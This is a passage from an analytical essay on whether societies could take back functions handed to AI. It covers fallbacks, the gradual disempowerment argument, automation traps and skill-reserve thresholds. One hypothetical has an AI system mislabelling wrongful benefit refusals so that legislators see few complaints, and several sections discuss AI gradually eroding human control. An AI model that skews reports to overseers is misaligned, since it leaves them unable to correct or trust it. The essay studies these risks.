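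Other steps are less final than they sound. The ministry cites chemical cleaning of the cooling circuit as an irreversible measure, but Indian Point 2, a reactor in New York, ran until 2020 after its operator chemically cleaned the cooling circuit in 1995. The German cleaning may have been harsher, since nobody expected to use the pipes again, but an engineer should check a claim of irreversibility before a government relies on it.

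The United States and Germany also dismantle closed reactors at different speeds. American owners have up to 60 years to finish decommissioning, so they can leave a reactor standing for decades. Since 2017, German law has required owners to start dismantling power reactors immediately rather than seal them and wait. The ministry notes that even pausing the work would require a change in the law. Germany had safety reasons for this rule, and owners who wait may lose the staff who know the plant. But the rule also means that Germany loses the option of restarting its reactors long before the United States does.

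Cost and law may rule out restarting German nuclear plants before engineering does. German power companies called restarts economically unviable in S&P Global's *German utilities say no way back for nuclear power despite market hype* (2024). In July 2026 the economics ministry rejected a €10 billion estimate from conservative politicians as not serious, taz reported.

Most handovers to AI have no single component, like a nuclear plant's reactor vessel, whose scheduled removal marks when the change becomes hard to reverse. Caseworkers retire one at a time, and no schedule shows when the last person who could train a successor will leave.

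### Would AI be easier or harder to give up?

Lead did one job in petrol, so refiners needed only one kind of replacement. AI systems read scans, write code and answer customers, and each use needs its own substitute. Giving up AI altogether would therefore be much harder than any of the phase-outs above. A society could still remove AI from one function and keep it elsewhere, as happened with leaded fuel, which many small aircraft still burn.

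Competition also makes AI harder to drop. A refinery lost little to its rivals when the ban on lead covered all of them, but a country that gave up AI alone could fall behind others in trade or war. The CFC treaty reduced this problem by restricting trade with countries that hadn't joined, and an AI treaty could try the same. Local functions such as answering emergency calls hardly need a treaty, because no foreign rival gains when a county goes back to human dispatchers.

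Phasing out a technology usually gets easier over time, because manufacturers learn to make the substitute more cheaply. If the substitute for AI is human work, a phase-out gets harder over time. Suppose a benefit claim costs $9 to process with a caseworker and $4 with software. If the price of the software halves, the extra cost of using a caseworker grows from $5 to $7, even if nobody has lost any skill.

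Software is also easy to copy and hide. When a factory breaks the CFC treaty, scientists can detect the gas in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. A downloaded AI model can't be detected this way, and another copy costs almost nothing. The most capable models are easier to control because they run in large data centres on chips from a few manufacturers, much as CFCs came from a few chemical companies. But a benefit office may need only a model that it can run on its own computers, which would be harder to control.

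## Can handovers that are each reversible be irreversible together?

Nearly every return described so far involved one function in a society where most other things still worked. Virginia could buy ballot scanners from companies that supplied other states, and the Finnish accountants could pay their old software supplier for help. If a society hands over many functions at about the same time, this outside help may disappear. It might then be able to take back any one of them but not all.

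### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting, and partly because these systems have needed people to function. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and consumers, who get most of their money by working, account for about 70% of spending. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a harmful ideology needs enough living believers to spread it.

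AI could remove this need. A government that taxed the profits of AI companies would depend less on taxing its citizens' wages, much as an oil-rich state does. Kulveit and colleagues point out that oil-rich states can often ignore their citizens more easily. Norway is an exception, but it was already a democracy when it found oil.

Losing influence in one sphere also makes it harder to keep in the others. A company that has replaced its workers has more money to lobby against rules that would bring them back. Remedies can also create new problems. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people have money again, but they rely on a government that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible", although they think people can still prevent it.

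In the discussion of *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, an essay about reactions to this argument, one reader asked why people whom institutions don't need haven't already been disempowered. Modern states support millions of people who will never work again. Another reader answered that workers care about relatives who cannot work. Affection and votes, like economic need, clearly protect people, but the protectors still have jobs that matter, and nobody has seen what happens when hardly anyone has such a job.

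The argument as a whole is therefore untested. A machine learning conference published a version of it, *Position* (2025), as a position paper, a category meant for arguments. Three steps in the argument matter most for whether a society could take functions back, and some have more evidence than others.

### Fallbacks that rely on each other

Suppose a region uses AI systems to balance its power grid, run its telephone network and schedule its fuel deliveries. Each operator has a manual fallback.

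| Function | Fallback | What the fallback needs |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Engineers switch the substations by hand | Telephones, to coordinate |
| Telephones | Technicians run the exchanges on diesel generators | Fuel |
| Fuel | Clerks arrange deliveries on paper | Electricity, for the depot's pumps |

Each operator switches off its AI system for a day, and each fallback works because the other two functions are running normally. Then a fault stops all three systems at once. The telephone exchanges run out of diesel, the depot cannot pump more without electricity, and the engineers cannot restore electricity without telephones.

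One fallback that works alone for long enough would break the circular dependency. If the exchanges keep enough diesel for two days and the engineers can restore the grid in one day, the region recovers. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, grid operators restored nearly all the power by the next morning. They had hydroelectric plants that could start without outside electricity, and connections to France and Morocco.

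Good evidence shows that power and communications depend on each other in this way. Grids need communication networks for monitoring and control, and those networks need power, as *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) describes. *6G Resilience* (2025), a white paper on mobile networks, cites research showing that systems that are each highly resilient can be less resilient when connected.

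There is less evidence that AI will make this worse. *Expert Assessment* (2025) warns that whole sectors might come to rely on the same few foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build their products. If three systems each fail on one day in 1,000 for unrelated reasons, all three fail together on one day in a billion, but if they fail only when a model they share fails, and that happens on one day in 1,000, they all fail together that often. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that humanity's resilience has depended on having many parts that fail for different reasons.

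*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a proposal for companies that depend on AI, calls a manual fallback "fictional" unless it has staff who can do the work and practise it. Each of the region's three fallbacks would pass this test, but all three would still fail together, so the region's operators would also need to practise with several systems switched off at once.

In a planned return, the region could avoid the circle by taking back one function at a time, but it might still run short of something all the functions need, such as teachers. Suppose three agencies each need 400 new caseworkers, and the only college trains 200 a year. Any one agency could return to human decisions in two years, but all three together would need six. If the return must be finished within three years, each handover is reversible on its own but the three together are not. This is true however capable the AI is.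 The region could open a second college, but only if it could find people to teach there.

### Returning alone

A company that still has people who can do the work may lose money if it gives the work back to them while its competitors keep using AI. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model an industry whose workers are also its customers. A firm that automates keeps everything it saves on wages, but all the firms share the resulting loss of sales.

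Suppose the industry has two firms. A firm that replaces its workers saves $4 million a year after paying for the AI, but those workers then spend $6 million less a year on the industry's products, so each firm loses $3 million in sales. The table shows the change in each firm's yearly profit compared with when both employ people, with firm A's figure first.

| | B employs people | B uses AI |
|---|---|---|
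| A employs people | 0, 0 | −$3 million, +$1 million |
| A uses AI | +$1 million, −$3 million | −$2 million, −$2 million |

A and B each earn $1 million more by using AI, whatever the other does. So both use it, and each ends up $2 million worse off than if neither did. If only A goes back to using people, its loss grows to $3 million, while B's loss turns into a gain of $1 million. An agreement to go back together would benefit both, but each could then earn more by breaking it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

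The trap exists only when AI would save each firm between $3 million and $6 million. Below that range neither firm would adopt it, and above it both would be better off automated. More competition widens this range. With ten firms, each bears only a tenth of the sales lost to its own layoffs, so it would automate to save anything over $600,000.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that retraining shrinks the problem but cannot remove it, that a universal basic income leaves the incentive to automate unchanged, and that only a tax on automated tasks removes the problem. In the two-firm example, a tax of $3 million on a firm that automates would be enough, because automating would then cost the firm $2 million more than it saved.

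This is a model whose main assumption fits a whole economy better than a single industry. In one illustration, workers spend half their income on their own sector's products, but few car workers spend half their wages on cars. A simpler form of competition may matter more in practice. If a firm pays people to do what its rival does with cheaper software, it has to charge more or earn less, whatever former workers buy.

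Countries face similar pressure. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the countries whose citizens have the least influence may end up with the most powerful economies. The pressure is plausible for armies and exporters, but not for benefit offices.

### Who would order the return

A tax on automation needs a government that can notice the problem, write the law and enforce it. If the government relies on AI for all three, it may keep the legal right to order a return to human control but lose the practical ability. Kokotajlo worried about losing this kind of influence.

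*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares this to the position of Chinese emperors. Under the later Tang dynasty, emperors had palace eunuchs carry urgent military orders because the civil service was too slow. Over time the eunuchs gained the power to decide which reports the emperor saw first, although he kept the final say. Niu argues that AI systems which search records, rank them and draft recommendations could gain similar power without anyone intending it, because approving a polished draft is easier than checking the records behind it.

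Suppose a legislature is considering whether caseworkers should decide benefit claims again. An AI system summarises the complaints, estimates the cost of hiring and drafts the bill. If it has filed most wrongful refusals under "incomplete applications", the members will see few complaints and a high cost for new staff. They can still vote to bring back caseworkers, but they have no apparent reason to.

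Niu looked for signs of this in data from many countries between 2016 and 2024. Countries with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Niu suggests that their governments may be dealing with failures out of public view, but they may simply have fewer failures. Niu presents the result as a check on whether the idea is plausible.

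In simulations from *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, people's capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if they have formal ways to contest AI decisions. These estimates come from the model's assumptions about how institutions behave, so they are not a reliable forecast for planning.

Governments also normally rely on other people's expertise. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) points out that the US Congress could not do the work of its agencies without entirely rebuilding itself, and that people may be able to learn more about why an AI system acts than about why an official does. Dependence alone is therefore weak evidence that a legislature has lost control. It matters more whether members have other sources of information. Victims, lawyers and journalists brought Robodebt's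 faults to light without relying on the government's software. A legislature that used one model to read complaints, estimate costs and draft laws would need people like them even more.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe only feedback that makes things worse and leave out people who see what is happening and fight it. For example, English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička expects societies to divide between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost work or freedom because of it. Fear of advanced AI could then change the technology's course before it arrives, which he calls a "social singularity".

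This is a real gap in the argument, although Jedlička overstates it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider that governments might restrain companies or that citizens might protest. They argue that these defences could weaken too, since, for example, police with AI could stop a protest before it grew. The machine breakers are also an awkward example, because the machines stayed. Jedlička acknowledges that revolts can strengthen the existing order if the authorities suppress them, and that people could still lose control permanently.

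His point about differences between countries is stronger. The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI differently, so they are unlikely to hand over the same functions at the same time. A country that kept its caseworkers could train new ones for its neighbours, much as the Merchant Marine Academy kept teaching celestial navigation when the Navy stopped. This would help most with local functions like benefits and health care.

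### Could governments coordinate?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies AI risks, argues that the leaders of a few governments and AI companies could agree to stop a race that was harming them all. Governments can regulate companies, and the leading states would face the same dilemma year after year, which makes cooperation easier.

The two-firm example supports him. Suppose both firms have gone back to employing people, and one secretly plans to automate again. It gains $1 million in the first year, but if the other then does the same, it loses $2 million in every later year. Cheating pays only if the firm values a dollar next year at less than about 33 cents today. Few firms are that impatient, so an agreement could last if each can see what the other is doing. Companies might need a law permitting such an agreement, since competition authorities dislike deals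 between rivals.

The hard part for states is seeing what the other side is doing. Davidson himself suggests that one country may refuse to let another inspect its AI systems for fear of losing its secrets. In *Also very rough response*, a discussion of Davidson's objections, one of Kulveit's co-authors added that the parties have to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperation, and no division is obviously right.

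Kulveit questioned whether the people formally in charge would keep any real power. The British government still does many things in the King's name, but the King decides very little. Another participant replied that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was beheaded and James II was deposed. If that is the better comparison, people who are losing influence to AI will notice and fight.

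Davidson thinks that if developers solve the problem of making AI do what people want, a few people gaining extreme power is about ten times as likely as everyone losing it. Those few could order the functions returned to humans whenever they liked, but for everybody else the handover could be as hard to reverse as if everyone had lost power.

### Was human judgement already declining?

Some critics accept the danger but think Kulveit and colleagues assume a healthier society than the one we have. In an international survey of adult skills, the share of Americans at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. Gilens and Page (2014) studied 1,779 policy questions in *Testing Theories of American Politics* and found that when most citizens disagreed with the rich or with organised interests, they usually lost. If people already struggle to judge and correct their institutions,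 they may hand over more work with less care and be less able to take it back.

The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. The pandemic may explain part of the fall in literacy. Critics of Gilens and Page note that middle-income and rich Americans want the same thing on most questions. Neither finding shows whether poor judgement by staff or voters led an office to choose its software badly.

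Kulveit and colleagues' argument can also apply if people start with little influence, since it requires only that they have some to lose. Even unresponsive governments have needed people to run them, which gave those people some bargaining power.

The criticism matters more for what returning the work to people would achieve. Australian officials were already making unlawful calculations by hand before Robodebt, so a government that returned such work to officials would also have to fix the old manual method.

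## Can a point of no return be measured early enough to set a warning threshold?

A warning that people can no longer take over a function is useful only if it comes while enough of them remain to do the work while others are trained. Gan and Gan published the most detailed proposal for such a warning in September 2026. They wrote about people who check work for errors when an automated checker is unavailable, but the arithmetic applies to any skill that fades and takes time to rebuild.

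### The reserve rule

Let K∗ be the capability an organisation needs while the system is down, q the share of its capability that survives each period, and L the number of periods before newly started training counts. If the system could fail now, the organisation's present capability, K, must satisfy

K ≥ q^−(L−1) × K∗

The capability an organisation must start with is the capability it needs, divided by q once for each period of waiting after the first. In Gan and Gan's example, an organisation needs a capability of 1, keeps 90% of it each period (q = 0.9), and gets no help from new training until four periods after the failure. If it starts with 1, it has 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 in the next three periods. If it starts with 1.372, it still has 1 in the third.

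The rule assumes that nobody is already in training and that people don't regain skill by doing the work during the interruption. If either assumption is wrong, a smaller reserve is enough.

Suppose a benefits office needs 400 skilled assessors to decide claims without its AI system. It had 800 at the handover, loses 20% of those remaining each year and takes two years to train a new one. To still have 400 when the first new assessors finish training, the office must start training them while it has at least 400 ÷ 0.8², or 625.

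| Years since the handover | Skilled assessors | Assessors a year later | Could the office take over without a gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 640 | Yes |
| 1 | 640 | 512 | Yes |
| 2 | 512 | 410 | Yes |
| 3 | 410 | 328 | No |

In year three the office has at least the 400 assessors it needs to take over on the day the system fails. A year after the failure it would have only 328, and the first trainees would still be a year from qualifying. An inspector who only counted assessors in year three would miss the coming shortfall.

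If the office falls below 500, it can still take the function back, but not without a gap. If it started training on the day of the failure, it would be 72 assessors short a year later, and the trainees could then make up the shortage. The threshold is therefore a point of no return only if the office cannot tolerate a gap.

The office can change the threshold by changing its plans. If 72 trainees are already due to qualify next year, 410 assessors are enough. If an emergency rule lets the office keep paying existing claimants last month's amount, it might need only 200 assessors, so the threshold would be 250 and the office would not cross it until the sixth year. But if training took five years, the office would need 977 assessors, more than it ever had, and could avoid a gap only by training people continuously.

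The result also depends on how often the office counts. If it counts monthly, the threshold rises from 500 to about 613, because assessors keep leaving during the second year of training. The office would then cross it between years one and two.

### Why better AI can leave a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan also modelled how much skill an organisation would choose to keep. They assumed that skilled people catch some errors even while the automated checker works. A better checker leaves fewer errors for them to catch, so the organisation pays for less practice.

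| Automated checker | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

People with no special training would catch 12.6% of the errors, so the organisation with the best checker has kept very little skill. It recovers most of its skill within ten periods, but only because training in this simulation starts to help in the next period. A profession that takes years to learn would recover much more slowly.

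The managers in this model foresee the loss of skill and bear the full cost of every missed error. Averaged over good and bad periods, the best checker still lets through fewer errors than the weakest (8.8% against 15.0%). With the best checker, the organisation is better off on average but much worse off when the checker fails. Requiring the organisation to be able to catch at least half of all errors at any time would raise its costs by about 15%.

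An organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors when the checker fails, instead of 50%. A benefits office may be in this position, since claimants bear much of the harm from its mistakes.

These percentages come from assumed costs and rates, so they are not forecasts. The direction of the effect is more credible, but it can reverse when a better tool makes expert judgement more valuable.

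### How to measure the reserve

Counting assessors is a poor substitute for testing them. At ICLR, a large machine learning conference, submissions grew by 60% between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make the decisions, grew by only 32%. A combined count of reviewers and area chairs would have hidden the shortage of area chairs.

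Gan and Gan propose testing people without the AI system on cases with known answers, some of them with planted errors. The test has to record false alarms as well as missed errors, or somebody who rejected every case would get a perfect score. The two rates give a standard measure of how well a person tells good cases from bad:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct cases wrongly flagged)

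Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, and someone who guesses scores zero. A person who catches half the errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct cases scores 1.645. To catch 90% of errors at the same false alarm rate, she would need a score of 2.926. Capability is the square of this score minus the square of untrained people's score. Her capability is therefore 2.46, and she would need 8.31 to catch 90%.

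| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Capability needed | Choose the share of errors that staff must catch and the false alarms they may raise |
| Capability held | Test staff without the AI system and subtract the result for untrained people |
| Share that survives | Repeat the test later, allowing for practice and training in between |
| Delay before training counts | Look up how long past trainees took to become competent |

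With 100 correct and 100 faulty cases, the standard error of squared d′ is about 0.8. That is precise enough to tell 2.46 from 8.31, but not to detect the loss of 0.37 in one period that the model would predict for this organisation without practice or training. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so each test would need roughly 3,700 of each kind to detect that loss reliably. An office could get that many by pooling the results of 37 assessors. It could also let a larger loss build up by waiting several periods between tests, but the warning would come later.

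### Deciding whom to test and when to worry

An office's average score may not show who has the skill. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that decides how much to involve workers in a task AI usually does better. If workers cannot leave, the firm involves the least skilled most, because they have the most to learn. If they can leave, it may concentrate on the most skilled, who prefer jobs that build their skills further. An office should therefore record every assessor's score, especially since Lambiotte found that who holds the skill affects whether a population goes back to unaided work.

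Singh and colleagues also distinguish the quality of an AI system's work from how often the system works at all. A more reliable system needs human help less often, which weakens one reason to keep people in practice. A long period without failures is therefore not evidence that staff could handle one.

Some failures also go unnoticed. *The AI Resilience Gap* gives the example of a lender whose model keeps scoring loan applications promptly after the lender starts serving a new kind of customer. The lender's monitors show a healthy service while the model's decisions get worse. The paper recommends deciding in advance how inaccurate a system may become before it counts as having failed. If the benefits office has exactly 500 assessors and takes a year to notice that its system has failed, it will have 400 when it starts training, so it would have needed 625 to avoid a gap.

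*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), by researchers at the AI laboratory of the bank Santander, proposes a warning that is much easier to calculate. The paper scores each job from 0 to 1 on four risks of automating it, including the loss of unwritten knowledge and the loss of resilience. If either of those two scores reaches 0.70, the bank should keep the human role. A separate warning for whole processes applies when automated steps account for at least 80% of the working time.

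This second warning has a large loophole. Suppose a bank automates all five equally long steps of a loan process, which sets off the warning. If the law then requires a person to supervise one step, the rule cancels the warning even though the share is still 80%. Yet a legal duty to supervise a step does not show that the supervisor could do it, let alone the other four.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues also assume that the resilience risk falls by 0.02 a year as AI becomes more reliable. Gan and Gan's model suggests that the damage from a failure could grow at the same time. The bank's researchers set the weights and thresholds by expert agreement and tried the method on simplified examples of jobs. The method is a reasonable way to decide which jobs to look at first, but it has not been shown to predict whether a bank could take the work back.

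### Thresholds already in force

Some regulators already require a minimum amount of practice. An American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the job. Operators also take a test every year and practise responding to abnormal events, in a simulator where necessary.

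An American airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings within the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly. This rule is easy to enforce, but it does not measure how much of each flight the pilot flies by hand. The Federal Aviation Administration encouraged more manual flying in 2013. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency could not determine how often pilots did it.

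The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to keep tested exit plans for outside technology services that support critical functions. British rules require financial firms to set the longest tolerable disruption to each important service before anything goes wrong, and to show that they could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible crisis. But a bank can meet the EU requirement by planning to switch to another AI supplier, so its exit plan need not preserve people's ability to do the work.

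The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As Gan and Gan point out, the act does not specify how these people should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how to check that they could do it without AI. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for many of them and August 2028 for others.

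### Drills, outages and a withdrawal

An interruption can test a fallback directly. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) describes a planned interruption in which knowledge workers kept diaries during four days without large language models and then gave interviews. A drill like this can reveal tasks that people did not know depended on AI. But four days is too short to measure relearning, and people can postpone difficult work until the AI returns. An office would learn more if the drill included claims it had to decide that day.

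Unplanned outages can be misleading for a similar reason. *AIDA* (2026) combines a register of AI outages with records of automated trading on blockchains. When AI coding services failed, traders paused the release of new trading software, but software they had already released kept trading. The traders may have been able to write code unaided and waited because it was cheaper, but the pause still shows that a service can run normally while the work of updating it has stopped. A benefits office might likewise keep paying people during an outage but have nobody able to implement a change in the law.

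Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in 2023 gave researchers an early test of what happens when people lose access to an AI system. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian software developers' output. Less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT, although developers resolved fewer reported problems. ChatGPT had been public for only four months at the time, so people had had little time to lose skills.

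A more recent test began on 12 June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Perez (2026) explains in *The Law of Stop* that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 had been public for three days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that its other models would stay available. The company restored access in stages and finished on 1 July.

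Many Fable 5 users moved to Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) used the 19-day suspension to compare developers who lost Fable 5 with a control group, based on how much of their code was merged into working projects. It found that having the stronger model did not help developers finish more work.

The change could still be difficult for an individual user. Gene Kim, who writes about keeping software systems running, had built a personal system of AI agents with about 50,000 lines of code. He told O'Reilly, a technology publisher, that he had expected to lose Fable 5 after ten days and had planned a drill in which Fable 5 would write full instructions and he would test whether Opus could run the system from them alone. He lost Fable 5 about one day into this plan.

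Opus took over in the middle of the agents' work. The logs still listed Fable 5 as the author, scheduled jobs kept starting, and the dashboard showed no fault. Kim regained control within hours because he found instructions that Fable 5 had mostly written but never filed. When he later tried OpenAI's Codex, switching took almost no effort.

The withdrawal was therefore a good test of whether users could replace one model with another, but not of whether they could work without AI, because other models remained available. To test that, an organisation would have to switch off every AI system its staff could use for the task.

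### What could make the warning fail

The first difficulty is that nobody has reliable estimates of how fast people lose the skills that AI systems now replace. The colonoscopy study, for example, recorded one disputed decline, which is too little to establish a rate. The benefits office would need 444 assessors if it lost 10% of their capability a year and 571 if it lost 30%. That range is manageable, but the rate matters most in the professions that take longest to rebuild. If training took five years, the office would need between 610 and 1,666 assessors.

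Tests also need agreed answers. Assessors can agree on how much housing benefit the law allows, but experts may disagree about whether a child is at risk. An agreed answer can still be wrong. If Michigan's unemployment agency had written a test while it was mistakenly averaging quarterly wages, staff who did the same could have passed.

Measurement errors will produce false alarms. Suppose the office has the equivalent of 520 skilled assessors and its tests have a standard error of 5%. About one test in five will then give a result below 500, even though the office has enough assessors. Managers who pay for unnecessary training may ignore the next warning. The office could wait for a second low result before acting, but it would then need a larger reserve to cover the delay.

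An office can also get a good result without improving its fallback, for example by announcing the test in advance, coaching staff on the planted errors or lowering the standard they have to meet. An outside examiner who used new cases and kept the date secret would make this harder. The examiner should choose staff at random, so that the office cannot send only its best.

An accurate warning is of little use if nobody has to respond to it. Perez examined forty AI laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when the system could run again. Perez also had two language models classify about 1,200 incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of them nobody had stopped the system.

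The reactor rule is stronger because it fixes the consequence in advance. An operator who misses too many shifts cannot simply carry on. Similarly, a benefits office could be required to start training more assessors if it has fewer than 500, and to have its current staff decide a fixed share of claims without AI. But the agency paying for this may already have spent the savings from automation, so someone outside it would need the power to enforce the rule.
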